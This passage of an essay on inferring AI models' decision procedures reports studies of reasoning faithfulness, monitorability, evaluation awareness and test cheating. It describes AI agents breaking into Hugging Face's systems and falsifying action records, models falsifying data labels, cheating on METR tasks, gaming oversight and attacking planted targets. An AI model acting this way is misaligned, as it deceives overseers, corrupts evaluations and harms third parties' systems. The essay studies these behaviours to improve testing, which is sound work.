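Psychologists faced the same problem in explaining how people choose between gambles. In *The Priority Heuristic*, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006) proposed a procedure that, unlike expected utility theory, does not weight payoffs by their probabilities. Given two gambles with no losses, a person first compares the minimum payoffs and takes the gamble with the higher minimum if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest payoff. Otherwise, the person compares the probabilities of the minimum payoffs and takes the gamble with the lower probability if they differ by at least ten percentage points. If neither difference is large enough, the person takes the gamble with the higher maximum payoff.

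Suppose the options are $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The minimum payoffs are $3,000 and zero, which differ by more than $400, so the heuristic selects the certain amount. If the options are a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, both minimums are zero, and the probabilities of receiving nothing, 75% and 80%, are too close to decide the choice. The heuristic then selects the chance of $4,000. Most people make this pair of choices, although no expected-utility maximiser would, because the pair violates the independence axiom. Brandstätter and colleagues reported that the heuristic predicted the majority's choice in all 14 problems of a classic set.

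Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, tested whether people follow the steps of the priority heuristic when they choose between gambles. They hid the payoffs and probabilities in boxes on a screen, which opened only when a participant moved the cursor over them. Someone who follows the heuristic should mostly move between gambles, comparing one minimum payoff with the other or one probability with the other. Participants moved more often between a payoff and its own probability, as they would if they were combining the two. This is evidence against the heuristic as an account of how people choose, even though the heuristic predicted many of their choices. However, the cursor records show only what people looked at, so how they used the information has to be inferred.

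*AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) gives a more recent example of different procedures that fit the same human data. The program mReasoner builds small models of possible situations and searches for counterexamples, and its predictions correlate at about 0.80 with people's answers to 64 logic problems. Anthony trained a neural network with 635 parameters to predict the same answers without an explicit search for counterexamples, and its predictions correlated at 0.82 on problems left out of its training. The two scores are not directly comparable, because mReasoner's comes from the full set of problems, but they give little reason to think that people use one procedure rather than the other.

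### Several explanations of one network

Looking inside a network does not always settle how it works, because researchers can disagree about what they find. One example is networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a clock with 59 numbers, which gives only 3,481 possible sums, so a tester can check every one. If two networks get them all right, their answers provide no further evidence about how they work.

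Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that start by placing the numbers around a circle. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 3, 0 + 4 and 6 + 10 all equal 4, and the halfway points of all three pairs lie on the line through 2 and 8.

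Pizza has a weakness. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is at the centre, which belongs to no slice. The algorithm is also less sure of its answer the further apart the numbers are. In terms of the network's logits, the score that each algorithm gives to a possible answer c for the sum of a and b is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

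where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Networks can make up for the weak spots by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle, it got 33% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

They concluded that a network with fixed attention used Pizza and one with ordinary, learned attention used Clock. (Attention controls how much each token influences the others.) With one circle isolated at a time, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. In Pizza, small changes to either input number have the same effect on the output. A measure of this symmetry was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the other.

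Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue instead that the two networks use the same algorithm, and that Clock, though possible in theory, does not arise in practice. They downloaded the trained networks, grouped the neurons in the first layer after attention by the circle they used, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group, and the points formed the filled disc that Pizza would produce. Neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza.

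According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from several pieces of partial information, despite low-level differences between them. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much detail to use in describing an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues' measurements still distinguish the two networks, but researchers can reasonably disagree about whether the networks use different procedures.

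Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that a single part could have several interpretations. When they started from proposed algorithms and used interventions to look for each one in the network, several algorithms fitted, and one algorithm could fit in more than one place.

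An umbrella program can have the same ambiguity. Program E stores only the number 0.75, multiplies it by the weather sign's ratio, and recommends the umbrella when the result is above 1. It gives the same advice as A. Many pairs of belief and utility give this number, and the program doesn't store the two separately, so a tester who changes the number can describe the result as a change in either one.

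Still, interventions can rule out many explanations. If the tester changes E's number to 0.25, E stops recommending the umbrella after dark cloud. This rules out both a two-row table and a number that the program logs but never uses. Similarly, Tsvilodub and colleagues' patches are strong evidence against the idea that the Bayes-trained Gemma's encoded beliefs have no effect on its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if researchers mainly want to predict and control a network's behaviour.

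Testing a claim about expected utility requires more specific interventions than researchers have tried on the flight models. For example, if a model recommends flights by expected utility, doubling its encoded dislike of high prices should halve the discount that makes a longer flight worth recommending. A model that simply favours cheap flights when it classifies the user as price-sensitive need not change its advice by exactly that amount.

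## Evidence from stated reasoning and from systems in use

Changing a network's activations requires access to its internals, which outside testers of the leading commercial models seldom have. But many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text shows how a model reaches its choices, a tester could learn the model's procedure by reading it.

Researchers call such text a chain of thought. The model produces it one token at a time, just as it produces its answer, so the text can contain a correct calculation that did not affect the choice, as umbrella program D's log does. Unlike D, a language model reads what it has written so far before producing each new token. It can therefore use the text as working memory, though the text alone does not show whether it did.

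### Reasoning that most testers cannot read

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of freedom of expression. They distinguish three parts of the model's response: the internal reasoning, which OpenAI charges for but does not show; a short summary of that reasoning, which OpenAI may supply; and the final answer, here a legal argument and a prediction. With the simplest of three prompts, the model used an average of about 1,700 tokens on internal reasoning and 1,300 on the answer, and the summary was empty in half the cases. Raina and colleagues therefore graded only the final answer.

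Three law students rated the model's arguments as more thorough when the prompt set out the court's method step by step. The average score rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the predictions did not improve. With the method 77% were right, and without it 82%, a difference of one case in 22. Always predicting a violation would also have been right 77% of the time. A good argument in the final answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model reached its prediction.

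Some outside testers can read the hidden reasoning by arrangement with the developer. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had access to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when evaluating the system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, could read the reasoning of Astra, Sol's successor, but not Sol's.

### Planting a hint

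A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reports what led to the answer. In the most common test of faithfulness, a tester asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, while DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions with six types of hint, for a total of about 36,000 hinted runs. In 10,276 of these, or 29%, the model switched to the hinted answer.

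*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases of hint influence in open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33%, so someone who saw only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. The 88% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's figures, because the questions, hints and scoring differed. It is also a generous measure, because it counts any mention of the hint, even when the model doesn't report relying on it, as in "the expert says C, but I will work it out myself."

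Chance can also make a model's stated reasoning look unfaithful. Suppose a model answers B half the time and C half the time, and a hint towards C has no effect on it. In a quarter of trials, the model will answer B without the hint and C with it. A tester who runs each version of the question once will attribute these switches to the hint, even though reasoning that leaves out the hint is accurate. Repeating both versions shows how often the model switches by chance.

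If a model mentions every hint, this shows only that it reports the one kind of influence the tester chose. The model could still pick an answer first and then write an expected-utility calculation to match.

### Tasks that require written steps

The case for trusting written reasoning is strongest for tasks that a model cannot do without it. Nwadike and colleagues explain that a transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can carry out before writing something. If it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, it can continue for as long as the problem requires. In an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t tokens can carry out any computation of t steps. When a task needs more steps than the layers allow, a correct answer therefore suggests that the model used the text to do some of the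 work. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that testers should check whether the written steps are valid and faithful and whether the answer is right.

This argument shows that the model has to write something, but the words may not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. It also applies only to sufficiently long problems. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested the argument by telling six models to answer without reasoning. Even with its thinking mode turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out explicit inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions.

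Lei and colleagues could turn thinking off completely in five of the models. When these models were strictly instructed to give only the answer, the share of open-ended responses that did so rose from almost none to about 40%. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that the models had been using at least some of the extra text. But accuracy stayed fairly stable on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

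Most experiments on rational choice offer only a few options, so they resemble the questions that models answered nearly as well without writing out their reasoning. The umbrella problem needs only a few multiplications. If a model can do them before it writes its first word, the calculation it writes may not affect its choice. A tester who wants the written reasoning to be informative should set problems with many dependent steps, then check that the model fails them when it has to answer immediately.

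### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that described chains of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, as Gizmodo recalled when Astra came out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second language model, can work out what a model did from the model's visible reasoning and actions.

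OpenAI tests how well a monitor can answer three kinds of question about a model: whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced its answer; which steps it took on a problem that only a few methods can solve; and whether its output has a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. The monitor's score combines its success at detecting real cases with its success at clearing the others, so a monitor cannot do well by flagging everything.

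When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains, some of them empty, which left out the evidence the monitor needed. In one set of health questions, the difference persisted even in longer chains. A planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of the change. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the change more often than Sol's did. The open-weight models showed the opposite pattern, so testers can't assume that the reasoning is always more complete than the answer.

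Astra also relies less on written reasoning than earlier models do. OpenAI found that it could do far more than they could when prevented from reasoning in text, including on tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have increased about tenfold. Newer models may therefore be able to solve problems without writing out the steps that earlier models needed to write.

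Astra also has more control over its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to write it only in lower case. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly, although nothing in the description helped produce the answer.

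OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning a difficult task requires inside unrelated text, so there is still a case for reading a model's reasoning on such tasks. OpenAI also notes that its findings about Astra evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade them, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

### How often models mention being in a test

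Written reasoning is also the main source of figures on evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the share of cases in which a model's reasoning showed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. The 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so these figures do not measure a single trend.

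In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Sampling error is small with 10,000 runs, so Astra's true rate under these conditions is probably between 0.10% and 0.27%. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because evaluation awareness was common and the testing period was short. Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that more runs would not show whether the rate applies outside the test.

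More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. Evaluation awareness appeared in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. The original runs came from several models, so part of this difference may be due to differences between the models rather than to the simulation. OpenAI also asked a judge model to pick the genuine record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfectly realistic.

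A tester can also set aside runs where a model mentions a test. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across these tasks, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. On tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%, so written awareness does not explain the improvement. However, OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence, so some of the reduction may come from Astra leaving things out of its reasoning.

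Setting aside the runs in which a model mentions a test works only if the model writes down when it notices one. Suppose a model matches the ideal reasoner in 99% of choices and mentions a test in half the runs. Even if all the disagreements were in the other half, it would disagree in only 2% of the choices there. But if the model recognised the test in every run, neither half would show how it chooses when it detects no test.

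Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". It uses "oversight gaming" only when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Another model judges whether this has happened by reading the chain of thought, but OpenAI acknowledges that this cannot establish whether the reasoning caused the behaviour. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but could not yet say how much this affected its actions. In earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

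Researchers need to compare a model's choices in a test with its choices in real use before treating them as a sample of its ordinary behaviour. Ideally, they would also run an experiment that changes only the signs that the model is being tested.

### Three time horizons for one model

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

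| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates can differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails at three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester leaves those tasks out and 70% if cheating counts as success. The first two rates put the model's time horizon below the length of these tasks, and the third puts it above.

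Each method also makes a different assumption about the model. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but cheated instead. Counting it as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. Leaving the attempts out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. More scores of the same kind would not show which assumption is right, because METR would still not know what the model could do when cheating was impossible.

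METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also warns that if future models visibly misbehave less, that could be a bad sign, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to stop cheating.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

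A record of the agents' actions would have shown them breaking in and looking for material connected with their test. That behavior is consistent with wanting to copy the answers, learn how the scoring worked or gain control of more computers, or with doing what other agents asked.

METR studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. It judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand the automatic scorer rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and were confident of this. They could already produce the answers the scorer expected, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

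That belief was false, because OpenAI had not set up any such check. Without the written reasoning that revealed the belief, an observer who assumed the agents knew there was no check would have seen no way for the attack to improve their scores and might have inferred some other goal. A tester makes the same kind of mistake by treating program C's false belief about rain as a strong dislike of getting wet.

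Apparent self-sacrifice is also hard to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that helped the others but risked failing their own tasks, and one agent, in its reasoning, described such a contribution as altruistic. But agents that recruited others to run these experiments sometimes argued that the recruits had already lost any chance of a good score. A recruit that believed this could take the risk even if it cared only about its own result.

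The agents' stated reasoning is more credible because METR noticed no interest in altering it, although many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions. However, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. There was also far too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Some of the attacking agents were copies of Sol, and METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR could not rule out that some of Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading.

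The agents' later behaviour offers some independent support for the view that they were trying to trick the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after the attack had produced little that would help them do this. But many agents' runs ended at about the same time, which would also have reduced activity.

### From incidents to experiments

The attack took place during a test, but it involved real systems and a situation nobody had planned. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown hundreds of them dividing up work or persuading one another to take risks. Observing systems in use can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, and it avoids some of the artificial features that help a model recognise a test.

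However, an observer cannot change one factor alone. The obvious experiment would be to tell the agents that the scorer did not check their methods and see whether they still attacked. METR could not run this experiment on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated that model after the incident.

After an incident, testers can sometimes build a controlled version of it. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra very hard ExploitGym problems and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. AISI simulated a similar situation and varied the instructions. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly prohibited internet use. The comparison shows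 that the wording affected Astra's choices, which a single incident could not have shown. But evaluation awareness is again a problem, because a model may recognize the simulation as a test.

No ideal answer is known for the incident or for these experiments. In the flight task, a computer could calculate the Bayesian assistant's recommendation in every round, but nobody has specified the prior probabilities and utilities that an ideal agent should use when its task may be impossible and its scorer may be checking its methods. METR could establish that the agents went beyond their instructions, but not how far their choices were from maximising expected utility. An agent that valued only its score and held the same false belief about the scorer might have joined the attack without any error in its practical reasoning.
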